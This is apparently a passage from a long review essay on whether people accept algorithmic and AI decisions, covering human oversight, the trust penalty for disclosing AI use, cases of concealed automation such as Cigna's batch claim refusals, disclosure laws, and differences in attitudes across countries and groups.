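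Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention likewise turned to the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency.

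Elish argues that the operators at Three Mile Island were blamed out of proportion to their control, though she does not deny that they made mistakes. Two or three famous accidents can't establish how common such disproportionate blame is, and in experiments by Zwald and colleagues on military drones, people blamed the operator less as the drone became more autonomous. But those respondents knew how autonomous the drone was, while newspaper readers in 1979 knew much less about the control room.

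In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that official policy encourages this. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, so the policies create a "false sense of security" about poor tools and shift responsibility from the officials who chose a tool to the staff who operate it. After a false facial-recognition match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

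Green would require agencies to justify a tool publicly, with evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. That would deal with the Detroit system better than any reviewer could. His argument is weaker when the tool is accurate, because a reviewer who rarely intervenes reduces accuracy only slightly and may still give people someone to complain to.

Blame can also shift from the human to the machine. Albright, an economist, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. This is consistent with judges using the algorithm as cover, since a judge who follows a program's advice to release someone has an excuse if that person reoffends.

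### Where acceptance is the main benefit

Adding a human reviewer to win public acceptance can reduce errors overall, even if the reviewer makes the program less accurate. Suppose the benefits office's staff, working without the program, would get 200 decisions in 1,000 wrong. The program alone gets 100 wrong, and the program with a reviewer gets 130 wrong. If the public will tolerate the program only with a reviewer, adding the reviewer prevents 70 errors. The program's accuracy accounts for all of that improvement; the reviewer adds 30 errors but makes the program politically possible.

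For hiring and lending, the evidence fits that description fairly well. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, professionals neither improved on the AI's performance nor blocked its discrimination, so an employer who adds a recruiter to a good program should expect greater acceptance but little other benefit. For bail, the description holds for most judges when they are compared with a strong algorithm, but not for the best judges, and probably not where the court uses a crude score that is harsher than its judges. The evidence from child protection looks more favourable to the human, at least when the tool malfunctions.

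It is too early to say whether human review makes medical decisions more accurate. AI now diagnoses simulated cases more accurately than generalists do, so it is doubtful that a generalist's routine second opinion adds much, but a specialist or a doctor who has examined the patient may have information that the AI lacks. The 2024 meta-analysis found that combining humans and AI produced a small gain in creative tasks such as writing or design, though this could have been due to chance, and a clear loss in choices between fixed options. Most of the decisions that people want to reserve for humans are choices between fixed options.

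Little is known about how accurately people review military strike targets proposed by a machine. Estimating this would require records of which targets reviewers rejected and whether they were right to do so. An investigation that starts from the strikes that went wrong will miss every target a reviewer correctly rejected.

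## Telling people about AI, and hiding it behind a human

An institution can keep a human reviewer to make an automated program acceptable, but saying nothing about the program is even easier. If people rate the same decision lower once they know a machine had a part in it, institutions that admit using AI will be judged more harshly than those that stay silent. Concealed automation means presenting a decision as a human's when a machine made all or most of it. Whether an institution benefits from this depends on how much approval it would lose by admitting its use of AI, how likely it is to be exposed, and how much worse exposure would be than an honest admission.

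*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this choice for people who post AI-generated content online. Viewers value content labelled as AI at a fraction *f* of what it would otherwise be worth to them. If the platform catches somebody who left the label off, viewers multiply that reduced value by a further fraction, *k*. In a simplified version, where the chance of being caught is *q*, hiding pays on average when

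(1 − q) + qfk > f, or q < (1 − f)/(1 − fk)

Suppose admitting AI use loses a fifth of the value (f = 0.8), and being caught hiding it loses that fifth and then half of the rest (k = 0.5). Hiding then gives more value on average unless the chance of being caught is above one in three. If admitting AI use lost only 2 per cent, that threshold would fall to about 4 per cent. The temptation to hide AI use therefore depends heavily on the disclosure penalty, which is the trust or approval lost by admitting it.

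Banning AI can discourage people from disclosing that they used it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that many journals forbid reviewers to use AI, so reviewers can't disclose using it without admitting they broke the rules, nor can they prove that they haven't used it.

### What the label costs

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, one at a time. Each applicant came with a prediction of whether they would repay, attributed to either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". Participants then learned whether the applicant had repaid. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, each marking a reliable borrower as a bad risk. In half the versions, all four of these borrowers were women.

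At the end, people rated the model's predictions about a third of a standard deviation less fair than the analyst's, although the predictions were identical. On the bell curve used earlier, a randomly drawn rating of the analyst would be higher than one of the model about 59 times in 100. People were also about half a standard deviation less willing to have their own bank use the model than the analyst.

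Participants' ratings of the analyst and the model did not detectably differ before the first mistake. Afterwards they rated the analyst higher, and the gap was widest when all the mistakes harmed women. They rated an analyst who wronged only women about as highly as a model that spread its errors evenly, and two participants made a point of calling the biased analyst fair. Fewer than a hundred people saw each decider, so the study could have missed a small gap at the start. But if the pattern holds, a bank loses little by disclosing its model before customers see mistakes. It has the most to gain from attributing the model's decisions to an analyst after they see them, which is when customers most need to know that a model is deciding.

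The largest body of evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which more than 5,000 participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of some of these drops: students' trust fell by 16 per cent when a professor used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm by 18 per cent when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20 per cent.

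Trust still fell when the disclosure said that the AI had only proofread or that a human had reviewed its output, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves, so *k* is below 1 in these experiments. Someone deciding whether to disclose would also want to know how often undisclosed use is discovered.

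Patients also judge doctors more harshly for disclosing that they use AI. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, had 1,030 American adults judge invented advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements stated that the practice used AI tools for diagnosis and treatment, and others that it never did. People who saw the AI version thought the doctors less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment. The published statistics imply differences of roughly half a standard deviation. That may exaggerate the penalty for disclosure, because a doctor concealing AI would normally just not mention it, whereas claiming never to use it can itself attract patients. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust in and Intention to Seek Help From Health Care Professionals* found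 that trust was highest when the doctor explicitly ruled out using AI.

The penalty looks much smaller in a study that let people read the AI's work. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each member read replies to a patient's message about a refill, a side effect or a possible cancer. Doctors had written some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had written the others. Members were told that the author was a human, that it was an AI, or nothing about the author, and what they were told was sometimes false.

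On a five-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher than the doctors' for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for making the patient feel cared for. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label. The two effects seemed to be independent, so with honest labels an AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a doctor's. A clinic could therefore disclose its use of AI and still have more satisfied patients, provided the AI writes better replies than its busy doctors do. Satisfaction would be higher still without disclosure, because patients rated unlabelled messages about the same as those with a human label, which suggests they assume that a human wrote an unlabelled message.

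### When the penalty fades

Schilke and Reimann examined again why disclosing AI use lowers trust in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Those who saw that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT trusted him less than those who saw no mention of AI (2.38 against 2.81). They propose that using AI strikes people as unusual, which makes them look harder at the person and find him less committed to his job and less sincere. They call this a loss of legitimacy, using the word in the broad sense of seeming proper rather than the narrower sense of having the right to decide.

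The penalty should therefore weaken as AI becomes ordinary, because nothing would then prompt people to look harder. The evidence for these steps comes from another mediation analysis with a small sample, but the prediction can be tested where AI is already ordinary.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disclosing AI use affects how reviewers judge a code author. At Microsoft, 447 software engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, with randomly assigned notes stating whether the author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A junior title lowered them by 0.18. Nearly 98 per cent of the reviewers used AI to write code themselves.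 Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company that found a clear penalty among reviewers who did not use AI and practically none among those who did.

Nobody checked whether the Microsoft engineers noticed the label, so some may have missed it. But they were more likely to mention AI in their comments on code with the label, so at least some of them noticed it.

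The penalty may not fade as people get used to AI. Reis and colleagues found a larger penalty among people under 45, who are probably more used to AI than older people, although they had not planned that comparison in advance. In Schilke and Reimann's earlier experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology, but it was still there. An engineer can read the code and judge it, whereas a patient has to take the diagnosis on trust. The engineers also used AI for the same job, whereas using a chatbot to plan a holiday may do little to make AI seem normal in a doctor's surgery. The penalty could therefore vanish in one profession and last for decades in another.

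### What people say they want to be told

Asked directly, most Americans want disclosure. In the Pew survey of June 2026, 72 per cent called it extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about using AI in their care. "Extremely" alone accounted for 44 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Kikuchi breaks the demand down by task:

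| Use of AI | Should tell me | Need not tell me |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes in an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

The demand to be told about AI is strongest where a mistake could cause harm, but more than half want to be told even when it is used for scheduling, where little can go wrong. So for some people, safety isn't the only reason they want to know.

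Many people also want more than to be told. In the same survey, 53 per cent thought they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI on them, and 63 per cent wanted more say, while 21 per cent were comfortable with what they had. Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* (2025) found that for clinical uses such as diagnosis, 54 per cent wanted to give permission each time, 32 per cent wanted notice only, and 14 per cent wanted neither. Asking permission for every scan might be unworkable for a clinic, and respondents did not have to consider the delay it would cause.

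Many patients don't know whether AI has been used in their care. In a Pew survey, 16 per cent said a provider had used it, 37 per cent said none had, and 46 per cent weren't sure.

People can demand disclosure and still judge whoever provides it less favorably without being inconsistent. A patient may want to know whether a clinic uses AI so that she can book elsewhere if it does, even if the clinic sees her decision as a penalty for disclosing.

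### Batches of refusals at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to check whether the company accepted the tests and treatments on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. The program flagged mismatches, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed the practice in March 2023, using internal records and interviews with former employees. It reported that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

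Cigna's managers and doctors knew how this worked, but patients knew only that the insurer had found their treatment not medically necessary, which sounds like a doctor's judgement. Few were likely to find out by complaining. When Cigna considered adding another test to the program, it expected that about 5 per cent of the people it turned down would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it dealt with cheap, routine claims for care patients had already received. The complaint that a doctor's name was on decisions no doctor had considered hardly depends on whether the tool counts as AI. Customers sued in a federal court in California that July. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including the argument that batch refusals violated plans that required a medical director to decide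 what care was necessary.

Nobody seems to have measured customers' trust before and after. Pew found low confidence in insurers' use of AI, which is consistent with the story, but people had plenty of other reasons to distrust insurers.

### Court orders that nobody had checked

In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented or garbled material. Neals's opinion, in a shareholders' lawsuit, attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them. Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes, named people who had nothing to do with the case. Lawyers in each case reported the errors to the court. Wingate replaced his order and attributed the errors to clerical mistakes.

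The judges explained what had happened only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals answered that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules and without telling him. Wingate answered that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and both tightened their procedures.

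The judges said they did not know that AI had been used to draft the rulings issued under their names, and the parties found out because of errors in the text. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is. An AI-drafted order with sound citations would not have prompted a letter. Known cases of concealed automation will tend to be the ones that went wrong, so the practice may look rarer and more harmful than it is.

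No poll measured the effect on confidence in the courts. The immediate harm was to the litigants, who had to wonder how much of the reasoning in their case was the judge's.

### Koko's messages of comfort

Koko is an online service where people in distress receive short messages of support from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that it had tried using GPT-3, a language model, to draft the messages. The helper could edit a draft or send it as it was. About 4,000 people had received these messages and had rated them higher than messages humans wrote alone, and replies had come twice as fast. But Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty. Koko dropped the feature.

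The helpers knew about the AI, but what the recipients knew is disputed. Morris's first account suggested that they had learned of it only afterwards, and critics accused him of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent. He replied that users had opted in and that the feature was not secret while it ran.

This is the only one of the three cases with any report of how the discovery affected people, and the only source is the founder, who published no data. The reported drop is also far steeper than the 0.13 points at Duke. People may need a message of comfort to come from somebody who took the trouble to write it, but care much less about who writes a reply about a refill.

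### What disclosure rules require

Rules can reduce the incentive to hide AI use by penalizing those who don't disclose it. Since January 2025, California has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health. The message must also explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The rule doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills, although most of Pew's respondents wanted to be told about AI use in scheduling too.

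The rule requires no notice if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message before it goes out, which is a large exception. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for published text on matters of public interest, if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

One argument for the exception is that a doctor who reads, corrects and sends a draft has adopted it as her own, as she would a letter her secretary typed. Patients would also soon ignore a warning on every such message, and the exception gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts. But California's rule sets no minimum for the review, and a doctor with sixty drafts waiting can approve them almost as quickly as Cigna's doctors approved refusals. When the review is nominal, the exception permits a mild form of human-washing, because the patient sees no label and, if the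 Duke results are a guide, assumes that a human wrote the message.

Telling a patient that a decision was "reviewed by a human" is better than saying nothing, but it doesn't tell her whether the doctor formed her own view before seeing the AI's suggestion. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) found that this affects trust. In two German experiments with 489 and 570 participants, people trusted an eye doctor's decision less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of the image (5.00 against 5.37 out of 7 in the first experiment). In the second experiment, the difference disappeared when the doctor examined the image before looking at the AI's suggestion.

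The disclosure patients like most can misstate who wrote the message. Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five disclosures, and a third put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." If the software wrote the draft and Dr. T. barely changed it, that wording reverses their roles. A plainer version, such as "AI drafted this message and Dr. T. checked it", would probably lose the clinic some goodwill. News readers, at least, seem to want the detail. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), around two-thirds preferred a detailed disclosure, and not every disclosure lowered their trust.

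### Whether acceptance won by concealment counts

One view is that such acceptance confers no legitimacy. Cigna patients who did not appeal had accepted, at most, a doctor's finding that their treatment was unnecessary. No doctor had made that finding, so their failure to appeal can't count as consent to what the company was actually doing. A poll would have shown that patients saw the process as somewhat legitimate, but they would have been judging a process that didn't exist. Tyler also found that people expect honesty, among other things, from an authority, so a procedure that depends on their not knowing how it works fails by their own standards, even if it feels fair.

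The case against labels is that a patient needs the right answer, and a label hurts her if it leads her to distrust a good diagnosis or a kind message. Raz's test even seems to support this, since a person might act better on her own reasons by following a hidden program than by judging for herself. But somebody has to establish that the program is good, and hiding it removes most of the people who might find out that it isn't. The institution is then left to judge its own program, and Cigna, for example, presumably thought its refusals were correct.

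A better argument for not disclosing AI use comes from blind review. Butler and colleagues found that engineers thought less of identical code when its author had a junior title, and they suggest that review tools might do better to hide such details. If mentioning AI also biases people against sound work, hiding it could be fair, like covering the names on exam papers. But everyone who sits an exam knows that the names are covered. An institution could be similarly open by announcing that AI may have drafted any of its letters and publishing how often the letters are wrong, while leaving individual ones unmarked. People would then know about the practice without being biased against a particular letter. This would suit a clinic's routine messages fairly well, but not a bail refusal, because the person refused needs to know what produced the decision in order to challenge it.

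## Differences between countries and between groups

Biały and colleagues reviewed studies of attitudes to AI and found that 28.3 per cent concerned the United States and only 10.4 per cent compared several countries. Most of the experiments described so far also come from the United States or western Europe, so the preference for human decision-makers could partly reflect what courts, hospitals and offices are like there.

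### Fear of an AI judge

The broadest comparison, *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* by Dong, Conway and colleagues, includes Nigeria, India, Japan and the United States. In each country, 500 people rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. In every country, people feared AI judges most or second-most of the six roles. In 17 countries, they feared AI journalists least or second-least.

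The agreement about judges is stronger evidence than the gaps between national averages. People in some countries choose the ends of a rating scale more often than people in others, which could make them look more fearful than they are. That habit shouldn't much affect how people within a country rank the six jobs.

Dong and colleagues asked people how much they feared AI judges, but not how much they feared human judges or which kind they would rather face. Their results therefore don't show whether people want a human judge. Someone who expects a human judge to want a bribe might fear both and still choose the AI. The researchers also acknowledge that asking about fear may have made people report more of it.

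The newest international polls measure concern about AI in general, so they are even weaker evidence of whether people want humans to make decisions. IT-Online reports a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. But someone may worry that AI will take their job and still not mind if it decides their daycare application.

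The surveys also disagree on which countries worry most. Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that people in developed countries generally saw AI as more of a threat than people in developing ones. But the 20-country study found India among the most fearful countries and Japan among the least, and Pew's survey found Brazil among the most worried.

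Dong and colleagues tested whether the differences in fear could be explained by how well people think AI could meet each job's requirements. Their respondents rated how much each job required eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI could ever have them. The researchers counted the traits on which AI met each person's requirements for each job. Each extra match went with about one point less fear, but the count explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation between individual answers. It explained 40 per cent of the variation in average fear between jobs and countries, or 15 per cent once the researchers allowed for some jobs causing more fear everywhere. The higher figures are not surprising, because averaging removes much of the individual variation.

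People also reported substantially more fear of AI judges than the count predicted, so something else about judging must worry them. They may doubt that a machine has the right to punish anyone, however fair and competent it is, but the survey had no question about that.

### Comparing the machine with the officials people have

People may also compare the machine with the officials they would otherwise face. Software may be an improvement for someone who expects the local judge to favour a friend's son, but it is a loss for someone who trusts that judge. If so, the demand for a human should be weaker where officials are corrupt or prejudiced.

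The 20-country study does not support this idea. Fear of AI in the six jobs did not correlate significantly with a country's rule of law, or with its income, religiosity or several measures of culture. But this is a weak test, because with only 20 countries a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and people asked about fear aren't prompted to think about the alternative.

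*Power in the Loop* provides more direct evidence from China's Health Code, a Covid-19 system that combined an algorithm's assessment of each person's risk with the discretion of officials. Respondents judged quarantine orders in cases where they were confident that they posed no risk. Some orders came from a big-data model alone, while others had a human make the final decision. Respondents were less likely to call the order reasonable when a human was involved, even after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government.

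Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration (a status many Chinese people regard as inferior) were more likely to see the fully automated order as more legitimate. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement. The researchers suggest that the first three groups expect officials to discriminate against them, while party members expect to benefit from an official's flexibility. Dong and colleagues cite research in which Chinese people cared less than European Americans about controlling AI, but a general cultural difference can't easily explain why party members and people with rural registration disagree.

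However, the order was wrong in every case. A program may misclassify somebody because it lacks information, whereas an official who confirms the mistake has had a chance to correct it. Locci and Massoni's players gave a human more credit than a computer for choosing the milder penalty, and people may also blame a human more for not showing mercy. Americans might therefore react the same way to a mistaken quarantine order, but the study had no comparison group outside China. Fear of criticising officials probably doesn't explain the result, since it should have made the human's orders look more acceptable.

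In Kenya, people accepted AI in a more limited role. For *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy as *Kenya Survey*, Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues surveyed 2,246 people in four nationally representative groups. In one case, the government has banned bodabodas (bicycle or motorcycle taxis) from shopping malls to prevent injuries. A man rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack and is charged with breaking the rule. Either a human or a "special computer program" does legal research to help the court reach its verdict. Across four such cases, people found the verdicts equally legitimate whether a human or the program had done the research, except for a small preference for the human in a case about sleeping in a station.

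Americans have found judges who take a program's advice about as fair as judges without one, and the Kenyan survey extends that finding to a poorer country, with a much better sample than most. It doesn't show that Kenyans are more relaxed than Americans about AI in court, since the American results were similar and a court made the decision in every version. It is still unknown how Kenyans would react if the program gave the verdict itself, or whether their opinion of their own judges would matter.

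Japanese citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the sentence. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked about 1,700 people in each of two experiments to imagine doing this. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either because he regularly beat her or because she was tired of his chronic illness. A judge and an AI always disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

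The average was 3.43 when the husband had been violent and 5.20 when he had been ill. It made no detectable difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison. Watamura and colleagues had expected people to follow the judge when there were reasons for mercy, but they didn't, and the second experiment had the same result.

The researchers conclude that jurors may give the two opinions equal weight. But jurors who ignored both would have produced the same averages, and the large effect of the husband's violence suggests that many people relied on their own view of the case. More than half of each sample failed the attention checks and was excluded from the main analysis. Because participants chose the sentence themselves, the experiments measured a machine's influence more than its perceived right to decide.

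People can favour automated decisions without distrusting officials. Watamura and colleagues cite an experiment in the Netherlands, a country with a strong rule of law, in which 958 people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters.

### Race and the human alternative

Comparisons within a country avoid some of these problems, because people live under the same courts but expect different treatment from them. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which 84 per cent of Black Americans thought that courts and police treated Black people less fairly than White people. If people compare automated decisions with those of the officials they have, Black Americans should be more open to automation.

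Fine and colleagues tested this with 1,800 Americans, a third of them Black, a third Hispanic and a third White. Half read about bail and half about sentencing. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool. On a five-point scale, legitimacy averaged 3.32 for expertise, 3.24 for the combination and 3.14 for the tool. These gaps are small partly because most of the questions concerned judges in general. The table shows ratings of procedural fairness, also out of 5, with about 100 people behind each figure:

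| | Bail, expertise | Bail, AI tool only | Sentencing, expertise | Sentencing, AI tool only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.48 | 3.09 | 3.59 | 3.49 |
| Hispanic | 3.36 | 3.21 | 3.44 | 3.09 |
| White | 3.38 | 3.15 | 3.41 | 3.21 |

Among Black respondents, relying entirely on the tool lowered the judge's rating by 0.39 points when the decision was about bail, a larger drop than in the other groups, and by 0.10 points when it was about sentencing, a smaller drop than in the others. There is no obvious reason for the reversal.

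Fine and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than other participants did. Black participants rated judges higher overall, including judges who used no AI, and race did not detectably change the effect of AI on legitimacy. For sentencing, Black participants rated the judge who combined expertise with AI slightly lower than Hispanic and White participants did (3.32 against 3.37 for both).

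A preference for machines appears more clearly when the question specifies who the human would be. Miller and Keiser (2021) studied cameras that catch drivers who run red lights. *Humans or Machines*, an early version of the study, describes a design in which respondents read a mock news story about a city that could police a dangerous junction with officers or with a camera. Miller and Keiser concluded that cameras may make traffic enforcement seem fairer to Black citizens where the local force has few Black officers. Black respondents who read about such a force were more likely to cite the risk of officers searching drivers, which a camera can't do, as a reason for their ratings.

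*Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao and Wright, 2022) reports a conjoint experiment in which Americans chose who should check applications for welfare benefits. Respondents of all races generally preferred a Black woman with five or six years of training to an AI. When no Black official was available, Black respondents had no clear preference between the AI and an official of another race. Respondents also expected the AI to be more efficient but less able to treat applicants equitably.

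Black respondents saw a machine as an improvement for police stops but as roughly equal to a human for checking forms, perhaps because stops can turn violent while checking a form is low-stakes. Both results suggest that people often want a particular kind of human. Most of the experiments in earlier sections described the human only as a judge, a doctor or an official, so respondents may have pictured very different people. This could also help explain why a reviewing judge closed only part of the fairness gap for Black liberals in the 2026 court experiments.

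A machine that seems neutral can still be unfair. Gipson Rankin and Moses (2024) argue in *Automated Stategraft* that speed and red-light cameras disproportionately burden Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods in the United States. A driver may reasonably prefer a camera to an officer and still be more likely to be fined because of where the city put the camera.

### People who depend on welfare

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports a survey of 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants. It asked whether they would prefer claims to be handled by public servants or by an AI that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

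Respondents who answered for themselves accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. But claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. The difference was 5.7 points in a British survey of 1,462 people, about half of whom received the benefit Universal Credit.

Other respondents predicted how the opposite group would answer. British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 4.2 points, even though they could earn money for accuracy. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, did not detectably improve non-claimants' guesses. An agency that consults a representative sample will therefore mostly hear from people who don't depend on the benefit and who misjudge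 those who do. However, differences of about 5 points in 100 are modest.

Some British respondents also read that claimants could seek redress if they thought a rejection was unfair. They believed this but were no more willing to accept the AI. An appeal that could take months may be little comfort to someone who needs the money for rent, though the survey did not ask about that. Job seekers, by contrast, valued an appeal highly.

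In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave accuracy nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much, which suggests that claimants are not especially impatient.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the comparison theory, in which the people who deal with officials most are those who most want to replace them. Claimants may have had better experiences with officials than outsiders imagine. They may also have more reason to fear the software, since welfare systems that use AI have already led to unfair refusals and false accusations of fraud. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to ask claimants how officials had treated them.

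### Age, income, politics and experience

The most consistent differences are by income. In Pew's survey, richer Americans were more comfortable with AI in their medical care, and welfare claimants, who usually have low incomes, were less willing to let AI decide. The 20-country study cites research in which people with lower incomes and less education reported more fear of robots and AI. But that research was about general fear, and there is less evidence on whether education affects how much people want a human to decide, after accounting for income.

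Findings on age are mixed. Younger Americans were warier than older Americans of AI in medicine, but Kramer and colleagues found no consistent effect of age or political views. Biały and colleagues likewise conclude that the effects of personal characteristics depend on the setting and the type of AI.

People's values may predict their attitudes to automated decisions better than their party does. In a survey of 614 Americans, Kim and Peng (2026) found that people who placed a high value on social norms were more likely to accept AI in hiring and criminal sentencing, while those who thought it left some groups vulnerable or excluded were less likely to accept it. Political views may also affect which human officials people distrust, so liberals and conservatives could favour replacing different officials with machines.

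Experience with AI can mean using it or being judged by it. Microsoft's engineers, who used AI themselves, did not think less of colleagues who also used it. But most of the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study said an AI had evaluated them before, and the sample as a whole still wanted a human in charge. The study doesn't show whether that experience made them less willing to be judged by AI, but it gives little reason to expect that people will come to like being judged by machines as it happens to them more often.

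### Samples and translation

Nearly all these studies recruited people online. Fine and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the 20-country study used a commercial panel matched to each country's population by age and sex. Where many people lack internet access, such a panel probably misses the poorest. If poorer people there also worry more about AI, the results will underestimate how worried the population is.

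The 20-country team translated its questions into local languages and back again to catch mistakes, but "afraid" or "fair" may still not have the same force everywhere. The single-country studies are even harder to compare, because Kenyans judged a verdict, Chinese respondents judged a quarantine order and Japanese participants chose a sentence. A better test of the comparison theory would present the same decision, made with and without a human, in several countries and ask respondents how much they trust the officials who would otherwise make it.

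## Whether legitimate authority requires a human decision-maker

Even strong public demand for a human decision-maker doesn't show that a machine has no right to decide. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. As the legal scholar Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision*, officials gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often. Some residents presumably lived with bad pipes for longer as a result.

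Public demand carries more weight once citizens turn it into law. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that governing power needs a good purpose, proper procedures and a holder with the right to use it, and that this right comes from citizens' democratic authorisation. If a legislature reserves bail decisions for judges, a court that hands them to a program exceeds its authority, even if the program decides better. A poll doesn't have this effect because it doesn't change who has the authority to decide. However, a legislature could also authorise the program, and a vote can't justify every rule, such as one that allows only White people to be judges.

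Demand may also matter because people who reject a decision-maker may not obey it. Peluso Lopes (2025) draws on Tyler's research in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* to argue that AI judges could lower perceived fairness and make people less willing to accept rulings. The link between perceived fairness and obedience is disputed. Even if it holds, it only gives a government a reason to keep people content, and a brief review by a judge seems to do that already. That reason would also disappear if people got used to machines. Huq suspects they will, and that the wish for a human may be little more than an "aesthetic preference".

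Philosophers and lawyers who think a human must decide therefore need arguments that would hold even if nobody objected to machines.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an argument that doesn't depend on machines making mistakes:

1. In a democracy, nobody should pass serious judgement on others without being open to the same kind of judgement.
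2. A program can't go to prison or lose its home.
3. Therefore a program should not pass serious judgement on people, however good its decisions are.

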